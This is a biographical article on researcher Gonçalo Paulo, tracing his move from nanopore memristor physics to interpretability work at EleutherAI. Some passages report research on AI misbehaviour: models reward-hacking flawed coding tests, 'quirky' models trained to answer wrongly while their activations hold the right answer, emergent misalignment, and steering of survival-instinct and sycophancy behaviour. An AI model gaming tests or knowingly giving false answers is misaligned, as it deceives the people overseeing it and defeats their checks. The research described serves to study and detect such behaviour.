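# Gonçalo Paulo: from nanopore physics to interpretability research at EleutherAI

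## Training in physics, nanopore research and the basics of interpretability

Gonçalo Santos Paulo is a Portuguese researcher on the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research institute. He trained as a physicist in Lisbon and Rome, and since 2024 has published on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand.

He took a bachelor's and a master's degree in physics at the University of Lisbon, then a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics at Sapienza University of Rome, where he stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. An undated CV on hello.cv lists these positions along with the EleutherAI post, which links the physics papers and the AI papers to the same person. He completed the master's in 2020, specialising in statistical physics and condensed matter. His doctorate was part of Sapienza's 36th cycle,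 which began in the academic year 2020/21 according to the university's brochure on industrial doctorates, *Dottorati di innovazione per le aziende*. Sapienza lists Alberto Gubbiotti as his supervisor and Alberto Giacomello as co-supervisor. Giacomello, a professor of fluid dynamics, leads the nanoCafé research group and co-authored all eight papers on pores and wetting that Paulo published from Rome. For the postdoc, Sapienza lists Paulo as an *assegnista di ricerca*, or research fellow, in its department of mechanical and aerospace engineering.

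### From oscillators to water in narrow pores

Paulo's master's thesis, *Synchronization of a binary mixture of coupled Brownian oscillators* (2020), is about how large groups of rhythmic objects, such as flashing fireflies or firing neurons, fall into step. He and his supervisor, Mykola Tasinkevych, then published the work as *Binary Mixtures of Locally Coupled Mobile Oscillators* (2021). They started from the Kuramoto model, a standard description of synchronisation from 1975, in which each oscillator k adjusts its phase θₖ (its position within its own cycle) by the rule

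dθₖ/dt = ωₖ + (K/N) Σₗ sin(θₗ − θₖ).

Here ωₖ is the oscillator's natural frequency, N is the number of oscillators and K is the strength of the coupling between them. A positive K pulls phases together and a negative K pushes them apart. The number r measures how synchronized the oscillators are. It is close to 0 when the phases are scattered and reaches 1 when all the oscillators are in step.

Paulo and Tasinkevych let two types of oscillators drift at random through a two-dimensional box, interacting only with neighbours within a fixed distance. In the first version, oscillators of the same type attracted each other's phases and those of different types repelled them. Each type still synchronised at any mixing ratio and repulsion strength, although both affected how long it took. In the second version, oscillators of one type were "contrarians" that repelled the phases of all their neighbours,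 including those of their own type. If the repulsion was strong enough, the contrarians could stop the other type from synchronising at all. That result may be of medical interest because researchers link epilepsy and Parkinson's disease to excessive synchrony among neurons, but the model is far simpler than a brain, since all its oscillators have the same natural frequency and differ only in how they couple.

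The particles' movement also affected how they synchronised. When they changed neighbours much faster than their phases could adjust, each one was in effect coupled to the average of the whole population, and all parts of the box synchronised at about the same rate. When they moved slowly, patches synchronised first and then grew. Paulo ran these simulations in LAMMPS, a software package for simulating atoms and particles, after writing the code for the Kuramoto interaction from scratch. He and his colleagues in Rome also used LAMMPS to simulate the simplest of their pores.

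The doctoral thesis, *Simulations and coarse grained techniques for wetting and drying of hydrophobic nanopores*, deals with materials full of water-repellent (hydrophobic) pores on the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Water may need hundreds of atmospheres of pressure to enter such a material. Once the pressure drops, the water can come out again by "boiling" at room temperature. Engineers would like to control both steps, which requires a model with atomic detail. The usual method, molecular dynamics, repeatedly computes the forces on every atom and moves each one forward by a tiny time step. But microseconds can pass before a pore fills or empties, which is very long for such a simulation, so an ordinary run may end before either happens.

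One way around this is restrained molecular dynamics, which Paulo used throughout the Rome work. It adds an artificial spring to the simulation, with energy (k/2)(N − Ñ)², where Ñ is the number of water molecules in the pore at a given moment and N is the target number. The spring holds the pore at a chosen degree of filling, even one it would rarely reach on its own. The average pull on the spring gives the slope of the free energy at that filling, and adding up the slopes from empty to full gives the whole profile. Free energy determines how likely each state is. Valleys in the profile are states in which the pore tends to stay, and the height of the hill between two valleys determines how long it takes to cross.

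Using methods of this kind, the group found behaviour that the textbook theory of liquids in narrow tubes does not predict. *The impact of secondary channels on the wetting properties of interconnected hydrophobic nanopores* (Paulo, Gubbiotti and colleagues, 2023) simulated pores joined by small side channels. Short side channels made the main pore easier to wet than a plain cylinder, and long ones made it harder. Short side channels fill with water spontaneously because hydrogen bonds can bridge the gap between neighbouring main pores. These bridges become rarer as the channels lengthen. *An atomistically informed multiscale approach to the intrusion and extrusion of water* (Paulo, Gubbiotti and Giacomello, 2023) used atomic-scale results in a model that tracks only the filling of the pore. This model needs much less computation, so it can simulate timescales closer to those of real experiments.

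### A pore with memory

Paulo's best-known physics paper, *Hydrophobically gated memristive nanopores for neuromorphic applications* (Paulo, Sun and colleagues, 2023), applies the same tools to electricity. The team built a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on what has happened to it before as well as on the present voltage, from a nanopore and a bubble. Paulo was the first of nine authors, who were based in Rome, Groningen and Chengdu. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* and is the most cited of the nine that Sapienza lists for him.

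The model for the device was the ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms (ions) through a cell's membrane. The channels that carry signals in neurons open and close in response to voltage, and electrically they behave as memristors. Their mechanism is complicated because one part of the protein senses the voltage and a chain of movements carries the signal to a gate elsewhere in the molecule. In a post on Springer Nature's community site, also titled *Hydrophobically gated memristive nanopores for neuromorphic applications*, the team wrote that they wanted a simpler mechanism that they could tune and engineer. They chose hydrophobic gating, in which a bubble of vapour acts as the gate.

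Their worked example is a simulated cylinder 1 nanometre wide and 2.8 nanometres long, with water on both sides. Because the pore is so narrow and its walls repel water, it has two states. In the dry state, a vapour bubble inside the pore blocks water and ions, so no current flows. In the wet state, water fills the pore and ions carry a current through it. At zero voltage, the dry state is more stable. To fill, the pore has to cross a free-energy barrier of about 18 kBT, where kBT is the typical energy of random thermal motion at a given temperature. The barrier to emptying is less than 5 kBT, so a pore that happens to fill will soon empty.

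A voltage across the membrane creates an electric field that draws the water surface into the pore, an effect called electrowetting. The wet state becomes more favourable as the voltage rises. In the model pore, the wet and dry states are equally stable at 1.2 volts, and the wet state is more stable above that. At 1.2 volts, the pore wets about a thousand times faster than at zero voltage and dries about 100,000 times more slowly.

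The pore has memory because it takes time to switch, so its current depends on its history as well as the present voltage. Suppose a pore is dry and the voltage jumps above 1.2 volts. The wet state is now the stable one, but the pore has to cross a barrier to reach it. This takes 1/k_w on average, where k_w is the wetting rate, and no current flows until then. A pore that was already wet would conduct immediately at the same voltage.

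A single pore is only ever open or shut, and it switches at random moments. With a few tens of pores the total current becomes smooth, and Paulo and colleagues described it with one equation for n, the fraction of pores that are wet:

dn/dt = (1 − n) k_w − n k_d.

The first term describes dry pores filling, and the second describes wet pores emptying at rate k_d. Both rates depend on the voltage, and the average conductance per pore is n times that of one wet pore. The researchers solved the equation for a voltage that ramps up and down at different frequencies. At 10 hertz the pores have time to settle at every voltage, so the array has no memory and acts as a non-linear resistor. At 100 megahertz the pores cannot respond and stay in their initial state. At frequencies in between, n lags behind the voltage, so the current follows one curve as the voltage rises and another as it falls. The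 two curves meet at zero, since no current flows without a voltage, and form the pinched loop characteristic of a memristor. The loop was largest near 100 kilohertz, and some memory effect appeared from about 100 hertz to 10 megahertz.

No one could put that pore in a cell-like membrane, because such membranes usually withstand no more than about 0.3 volts. A usable pore has to be dry at zero voltage, become wet before the voltage damages the membrane, and switch reasonably fast in both directions. Taking ten seconds as the limit for switching, the team estimated that only pores around a nanometre wide or less, and about as long as they are wide, meet these conditions. Wider pores would not dry out again, and longer ones would need too much voltage.

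The team chose Fragaceatoxin C (FraC), a natural protein pore of about the right size. It is a toxin of the sea anemone *Actinia fragacea* that other researchers already used to detect single molecules. The team replaced two amino acids in the pore's narrowest part with phenylalanine, which repels water. A ring of aspartic acid sits between them and gives the pore a built-in control, because it carries a charge in neutral water and loses it in acid. In a simulation with about 215,000 atoms, the narrow part had only a wet state at neutral pH, while at pH 3.8 it had both wet and dry states, with the dry one more likely.

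In the experiments, the current through a single mutated pore jumped back and forth between a high and a low level at pH 3.8 and a steady 50 millivolts. It did not do this at pH 7.5, and neither did the current through the unmutated toxin. As the simulation had predicted, whether the mutated pore gated depended on whether its narrow part carried a charge. This is the paper's best evidence for the bubble, which nobody observed directly. Some smaller steps in the current remain unexplained. They might come from leaks through the membrane or from the flexible protein itself.

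Under a cycling voltage the FraC pores also gave a pinched loop, though the published curve is an average over 35 repetitions of the cycle in recordings from single pores. The loop's shape differed from the model's because the model pore is symmetrical and responds the same way to positive and negative voltages, while FraC is conical and unevenly charged, so one direction of voltage opens it and the other closes it.

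The team used this asymmetry to produce what they called learning and forgetting. They put fewer than five pores in a membrane and applied a series of voltage pulses: four positive, two negative and four positive again. The current grew from pulse to pulse during the positive runs and shrank during the negative one. A series that began with negative pulses gave the reverse pattern. "Learning" here means only that conductance rises with repeated stimulation, much as a connection between two neurons can strengthen with use. The device used a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event, roughly a thousandth of what an earlier fluid-based memristor needed and within the range of 0.01 to 10 picojoules that Paulo and colleagues cite for one voltage spike in a biological neuron. They warn that direct comparison is difficult. The figure includes only the energy lost in the current through the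 membrane, and a working computer would also need wiring and control circuits.

Paulo had presented an earlier stage of the idea, aimed at building a whole neuron, to the American Physical Society in 2022, in a talk with Gubbiotti and Giacomello entitled *Building an artificial neuron with simple hydrophobic nanopores*. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had described the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre with equations for channels that open and close at rates set by the voltage. Paulo and his co-authors used the opening rates of their simulated pore to write equations of the same form for its conductivity, and placed the pore in a similar circuit to study how it could generate neuron-like pulses. The final report on HyGate, Giacomello's project with European Research Council funding, later listed both the pores and a spiking circuit among the results. The report, *Hydrophobic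 Gating in nanochannels*, is on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

The 2023 paper opens with artificial intelligence. Ordinary computers store data in one place and process it in another, and moving it between the two takes time and energy. Brains do both in the same place, and neuromorphic hardware, which is built on that principle, might run AI systems using less time and energy. This was the group's case for a new device, and it doesn't show why Paulo later changed field. The AI systems he went on to study run on conventional chips, and his research is about what they compute.

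### Language models, neurons and features

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list by multiplying the numbers by weights set during training and adding information from other tokens. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

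The units in these layers are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, but these numbers are hard to interpret because they come without labels.

One way to label a neuron is to collect the passages of text that activate it strongly and see what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but many others respond to several unrelated things, perhaps a legal phrase, a kind of computer code and the names of rivers, and no short description fits them. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, or equivalently as a direction in the space of activations.

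For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Concept A is the pair of activations (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), which form three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts and the second's with both B and C, so neither neuron stands for a single concept. The concepts are still easy to tell apart if only one is present at a time. The test for a concept is to multiply the activations by its arrow, number by number, and add up the results. If A is present, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C give −0.5. Setting negative results to zero leaves only A. When several concepts are present at once, the tests start to interfere, so the scheme depends on most concepts being absent most of the time.

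In a real model nobody knows the arrows in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that takes in a list of activations x from the language model and tries to rebuild the same list from a few active units chosen out of very many. In a common form it computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The first step turns x into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second step turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most of f at zero. Some versions keep most entries at zero by penalizing the size of f, and others keep only the largest few entries.

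Each hidden unit of the SAE, meaning each position in f, is a feature. Its activation measures how strongly the feature is present on a given token, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt list. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three hidden units could recover A, B and C exactly. An SAE for a language model may have tens of thousands of features, or millions.

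Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one thing a person can recognise, whereas a neuron often mixes several. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards an accurate copy built from few parts, regardless of whether those parts make sense to a person. The features also come without names, so someone has to read the text on which each one is active and write a description. At a few minutes per feature, describing a million of them would take one person decades.

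## Joining EleutherAI and the first interpretability study

The nanopore memristor paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in December 2023. Paulo, by then a member of EleutherAI, released his first interpretability paper in April 2024. More nanopore papers followed later that year, but a finished study can take many months to be published, so the overlap doesn't show that he held both posts at once. Neither his hello.cv profile, which places him in Lisbon, nor his profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, gives a start date or a reason for the change.

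### EleutherAI and its interpretability team

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023. Its 15 full- and part-time staff work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, still largely on Discord. As other organisations began to release large models, EleutherAI moved from building them towards studying them. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of transformers, along with copies saved at different points in training and the order of the training data. Paulo has used Pythia models in several experiments.

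Nora Belrose heads the interpretability team. On 2 December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed two other people on it, Paulo and David Johnston, both as Members of Technical Staff. The team studies interpretability methods, how models change during training, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Its safety work includes safeguards that still function when anyone can download and retrain a model. It also includes research on, as EleutherAI describes it, when a model's answer reflects what it knows rather than what training has rewarded it for saying.

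EleutherAI's recent project *Investigating reward hacking* studies how models learn to pass tests by exploiting flaws in them. Researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. They trained existing models further on examples of 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The researchers plan to test whether interpretability methods can detect or prevent such cheating.

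A grant from Open Philanthropy supported Paulo and Belrose's early work together, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), they tried to replace part of a language model with written explanations. According to the paper's contribution statement, they had the idea together, and Paulo ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Belrose trained the sparse networks for the experiments, suggested a way to correct badly scaled predictions, and made substantial revisions. Paulo's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists seven different works from April 2024 to July 2025, six of them co-authored with Belrose.

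### Recurrent networks and transformers

Paulo's first study with Belrose, and with Thomas Marshall of EleutherAI, was about recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. Most language models are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. An RNN instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the state:

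sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Here xₜ is the current token's list of numbers, and sₜ₋₁ and sₜ are the states before and after it. The state always has the same size, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. But everything the network retains from the text has to fit into that fixed space.

Older RNNs were slow to train because they had to compute each state after the one before. Two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, avoid this by using only associative updates, meaning the steps can be grouped in any way. Addition is also associative, so to compute a + b + c + d, one processor can add a and b while another adds c and d. By 2024, models of both types performed about as well as transformers of the same size. If future AI systems used such designs, interpretability tools made for transformers might not work on them.

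In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three experiments previously done on transformers and repeated them on two RNNs, Mamba and RWKV. Belrose had the idea, Paulo ran the Mamba experiments, Marshall ran the RWKV ones, and all three wrote the paper. The AAAI conference published it the next year as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025).

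There was a good reason to expect the tools to transfer. In modern transformers and in both of these RNNs, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is the list that enters layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. All three experiments read or change this list.

### Steering a model's behaviour

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change what it does. Paulo and his co-authors used a method and dataset that Nina Rimsky and colleagues had published in 2023. The dataset consists of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would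 make it use more slang. The steering vector for behaviour z at layer l is

actₗ = E[hₗ | z] − E[hₗ | not z],

the average activation over prompts that show the behaviour minus the average over those that don't. Adding the vector should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. The researchers multiplied it by a number, usually between −3 and 3, to set the direction and strength.

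They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. This was a fair test of the architecture because both models were trained on the same text collection, SlimPajama, and the team gave both the same extra training on chat. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model to Llama 2, Meta's transformer of the same size. That comparison was less controlled because Meta had trained Llama 2 for chat in its own way.

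Steering worked on the RNNs without any changes to the method, but the effects were modest. The middle layers responded most in every model. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in Mamba was 0.15 in the probability of showing a "survival instinct", and the largest in BTLM was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely affected refusal or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more predictably, since a larger multiplier didn't always have a larger effect on Llama 2. The team reported the layer with the largest effect for each multiplier, so the figures are best cases, and a layer chosen in advance might do worse.

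The researchers had expected RNNs to be easier to steer, because so much information passes through the compressed state. They tested this by computing a second vector from the states:

stateₗ = E[sₗ | z] − E[sₗ | not z].

Adding this vector to the state changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Using it together with the activation vector usually had a slightly larger effect than using either alone, but always less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination was slightly weaker than one vector alone. The two vectors probably do partly the same thing because the activations feed into the state. The state gave researchers another place to intervene, but the results don't show that RNNs are easier to steer than transformers.

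State steering was more convenient in one way when the model wrote freely, because a change to the state carries forward. Paulo and colleagues made the change only once, just before the reply, whereas activation steering adds its vector at every token. They asked the RWKV model for a story about dogs and steered it with vectors each made from a single pair of instructions. With the vector for "Use French" minus "Write in English", at a multiplier of 0.5, the model wrote in French about a dog named Harry who loved chips. With the vector for the style of a text message minus the style of a novel, it wrote a chatty message with hashtags at a multiplier of 1, and at 2 the entire story was "U ok?". The team chose these examples and did not measure how often the method works.

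### Reading predictions from the middle layers

A language model makes its prediction only after the last layer, but the layers before it can already contain a rough version. The simplest way to read this is the logit lens. Normally the model rescales the final list of numbers (an operation called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens does the same to a list from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

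LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[hₗ] W_U.

This can give poor results because a middle layer may encode information differently from the last one. The tuned lens, which Belrose and others developed in 2023, first translates the list with a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

Each layer has its own translator, trained to make the prediction from that layer as close as possible to the model's final one.

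Paulo trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for an RWKV model with 3 billion. These models and the Pythia transformers he compared them with were all trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

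Mamba differed in that its early layers gave back the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and lists back into tokens at the end, so a list that has hardly changed turns back into the token it came from. The team thought this shared table, a design choice unrelated to recurrence, might also explain why Mamba's tuned lenses predicted less well than those for RWKV and Pythia at the same relative depth.

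### Finding correct answers inside models that give wrong ones

The third experiment dealt with a problem in supervising AI models, which may give a false answer even when their activations contain the correct one. If people could read the correct answer from the activations, they could check the model on questions too hard for them to answer themselves. Alex Mallen and Belrose had built test cases for this in 2023, called "quirky" models, which were fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did.

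Paulo repeated the experiment with Mamba 2.8B and BTLM, using eleven true-or-false tasks that ranged from arithmetic to judging a text's sentiment. He used probes, simple classifiers that compute a score from one layer's activations. He trained them on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. He measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

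Averaged over the tasks, six kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's summary table lists 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but its task-by-task results average 0.71.) The best probe for both models was one of the simplest, based on the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Most probes scored 0.97 or 0.98 on sentiment, but on squaring and modular arithmetic they did no better than chance in either model. A probe of this kind is useful only if people know which questions it works on, which is hardest to know for questions they can't answer themselves.

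The researchers also tried to detect when a model was in its unreliable mode, without asking which answer was true. They combined the probe scores from all layers into one list x for each question and measured how far it lay from the lists for easy Alice questions:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average of the Alice lists and Σ describes how they normally vary, so deviations in unusual directions count for more. A large distance suggests that the model is processing the question abnormally. This detector separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, slightly below the 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

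The three experiments show that methods that read or change the residual stream can work on quite different architectures. They don't cover methods that trace how individual parts of a network work together to produce an answer, which the team left for future work. Those methods depend more on how the network moves information between tokens, which is where RNNs and transformers differ most.

### Finding errors in scientific papers

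Paulo's one AI paper from this period without Belrose was about whether language models can check scientific work. He was the ninth of its eleven authors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test using 83 papers from ten fields with 91 known errors. The team started from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published research. They kept only errors that the original authors had admitted and that a reader could find from the paper alone. Faulty equations or proofs accounted for 37 of the errors and duplicated figures for 27. Retractions followed 32 of the errors, and published corrections followed the other 59.

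Each of ten models received the full text and images of a paper and had to list its errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors in an average run, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs and none of the duplicated figures.

Son and colleagues counted every other reported problem as a false alarm, although some could have been real errors that no one had noticed. To check, they had experts review reports from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on papers in mathematics and materials science. The experts found one such error, a wrong unit that Gemini had reported in a materials science paper. In the same paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other for the final mixture. The models tested all date from April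 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

ML Anthology's *Paulo, Gonçalo* lists two of his 2025 papers with Belrose on sparse autoencoders under the 2026 ICLR conference. His new papers since July 2025 have been about data attribution, the study of how individual training examples affect a model. In principle, researchers could measure an example's effect by training the model again without it. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so they look for ways to estimate the result.

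For a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Louis Jaburi, Paulo and three colleagues applied data attribution to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A second language model scores a group of the first model's replies by how strongly they show the behaviour, and the method uses these scores to find the training examples that contributed most. Removing those examples reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier for harmful data, and in some cases more.

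Paulo was also the second author of *Concept Influence* (2026), a paper led by Matthew Kowal of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Data attribution usually starts from examples of a behaviour, but *Concept Influence* starts from a direction in the model's activations, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. This connects data attribution to Paulo's main line of research, since a feature that represents a recognisable concept can be traced to the data behind it. According to a summary on FAR.AI's *All Publications* page, simple approximations matched or outperformed standard methods and ran over 20 times faster, but they got worse when the data changed significantly.

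Bergson is an open-source library of data attribution methods, which Jaburi, Paulo and their colleagues had already used for the 2025 workshop paper. Paulo wrote the June 2026 paper describing it with eight colleagues, including Johnston and Belrose. The library's most accurate method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight and works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's behaviour. Methods that need less computation use only the finished model. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by retraining GPT-2, a small, old language model, 400 times and checking how well each method had predicted the results. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and between 0.18 and 0.39 for the others. But MAGIC needs access to the training run, so for a model released only in its final form, it can trace only the further training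 that researchers do themselves.

The team also used MAGIC to look for text that teaches a model about biosecurity. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered such text out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from text related to biosecurity, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC had rated most influential. The model's error on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

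## Explaining millions of features automatically

Before he turned to data attribution, Paulo worked mainly on describing the features of sparse autoencoders, which are far too numerous for people to label by hand. OpenAI researchers had shown in 2023 that a language model could do part of this work. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 was active and asked for a short explanation of the pattern. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting, from the explanation alone, how strongly it would activate on each token of a text. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

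Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own approach would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI released an open-source library, sae-auto-interp, with the post. Caden Juang wrote most of the code. Paulo ran the experiments on explaining and scoring, and labelled 35 features himself for them.

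The full study appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning the next year. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explained features from SAEs for two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also introduced five new ways to score the explanations.

### From activations to an explanation

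The pipeline starts by recording when each feature is active. The researchers ran the models on 10 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, in passages of 256 tokens. This was too little text for some features. In each layer of Gemma, with SAEs of 131,000 features, about 30% of the features activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. This was partly because the passages were short. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAEs, only 5% never activated.

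For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 examples on which the feature was active, each 32 tokens long. Brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each example gives their strengths. The explainer is prompted to describe briefly what the examples have in common. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200. The short examples keep the cost down, but they probably hide any pattern that spans more text.

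The paper illustrates the process with a feature active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often a return or reversal. The scorer, a language model given only this explanation, then sorted five new passages. It marked three as active, which contained the phrases "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven". It marked a passage about a baritone and one about "students entering" as inactive. The explanation works here, but it is loose, since "return" is a noun in one of the original examples and "entering" is also a verb of directional movement.

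### Explanations as yes-or-no classifiers

Paulo and his co-authors judge an explanation by how well it separates text where a feature is active from text where it isn't. They chose this test because features are rarely active. In the 131,000-feature SAEs, fewer than 60 features are active on a typical token, so the average feature is inactive on more than 99.9% of tokens. Most of the variation in its activation is therefore between "off" and "on". A predictor that gave the feature's average active value whenever it predicted activity, and zero otherwise, would capture most of that variation. Simulation scoring traditionally uses only passages where the feature is active, so it can't show whether an explanation also fits a lot of text where the feature is inactive.

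A good explanation of a feature needs both high precision and high recall. The 2024 blog post gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text contains the word "stop" 100 times, 10 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" matches all 20 active cases, so its recall is 100%. But it matches 100 cases in total, so its precision is only 20%. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 100% but a recall of 50%.

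Four of the five new methods test this kind of separation:

- **Detection** shows the scorer a mixture of passages and asks which ones activate the feature. The scorer doesn't have to find the active token.
- **Fuzzing** marks particular tokens in each passage and asks whether the marks are correct. If the explanation is "words related to American football positions", a mark on "tight end" is correct, but a mark on "about" in a passage about coaches is not.
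- **Surprisal** measures whether the explanation helps a language model predict the passage.
- **Embedding** treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, and passages that activate the feature should be closer to the query than others.

For surprisal, the value of explanation z for passage x is

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀),

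where p is the probability the scorer gives to the passage and z₀ is a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". If the explanation makes a passage twice as likely, V is log 2, or about 0.69. The score is the AUROC for telling active passages from inactive ones by their V. Embedding scores use the same measure, with similarity to the query in place of V.

An explanation can score well on fuzzing and poorly on another scoring method. One Gemma feature was active on "is" in sentences such as "this is needed because". Its explanation, roughly verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as a linking verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because linking verbs occur in almost any passage. The explanation for another feature, which was active on web addresses with query parameters, scored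 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict which parts of the address were active.

To see which scores matched human judgement, the team had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and each score, and the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 examples each. The costs are for Llama 70B, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

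| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation applies when the scorer processes all the tokens at once. This requires access to the probabilities it assigns to tokens in the prompt, which companies with closed models don't provide. With only 81 explanations, the small differences among the top three correlations mean little, but fuzzing and detection matched human judgement about as closely as simulation did, and at most a fifth of the price. Still, scoring a million explanations by fuzzing or detection would cost about 30 times as much as writing them.

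### How good the explanations were

For the 131,000-feature Gemma SAEs, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. Explanations of Llama features scored somewhat higher, at 0.81 and 0.83 for SAEs on the residual stream. Explanations of ordinary neurons scored much lower. Even when the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, the medians were 0.62 and 0.59 for Gemma and 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama.

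A stronger explainer made little difference beyond a certain point. Llama 70B scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and as a person who explained 100 features, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.70 on both tests. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and did not improve the scores much.

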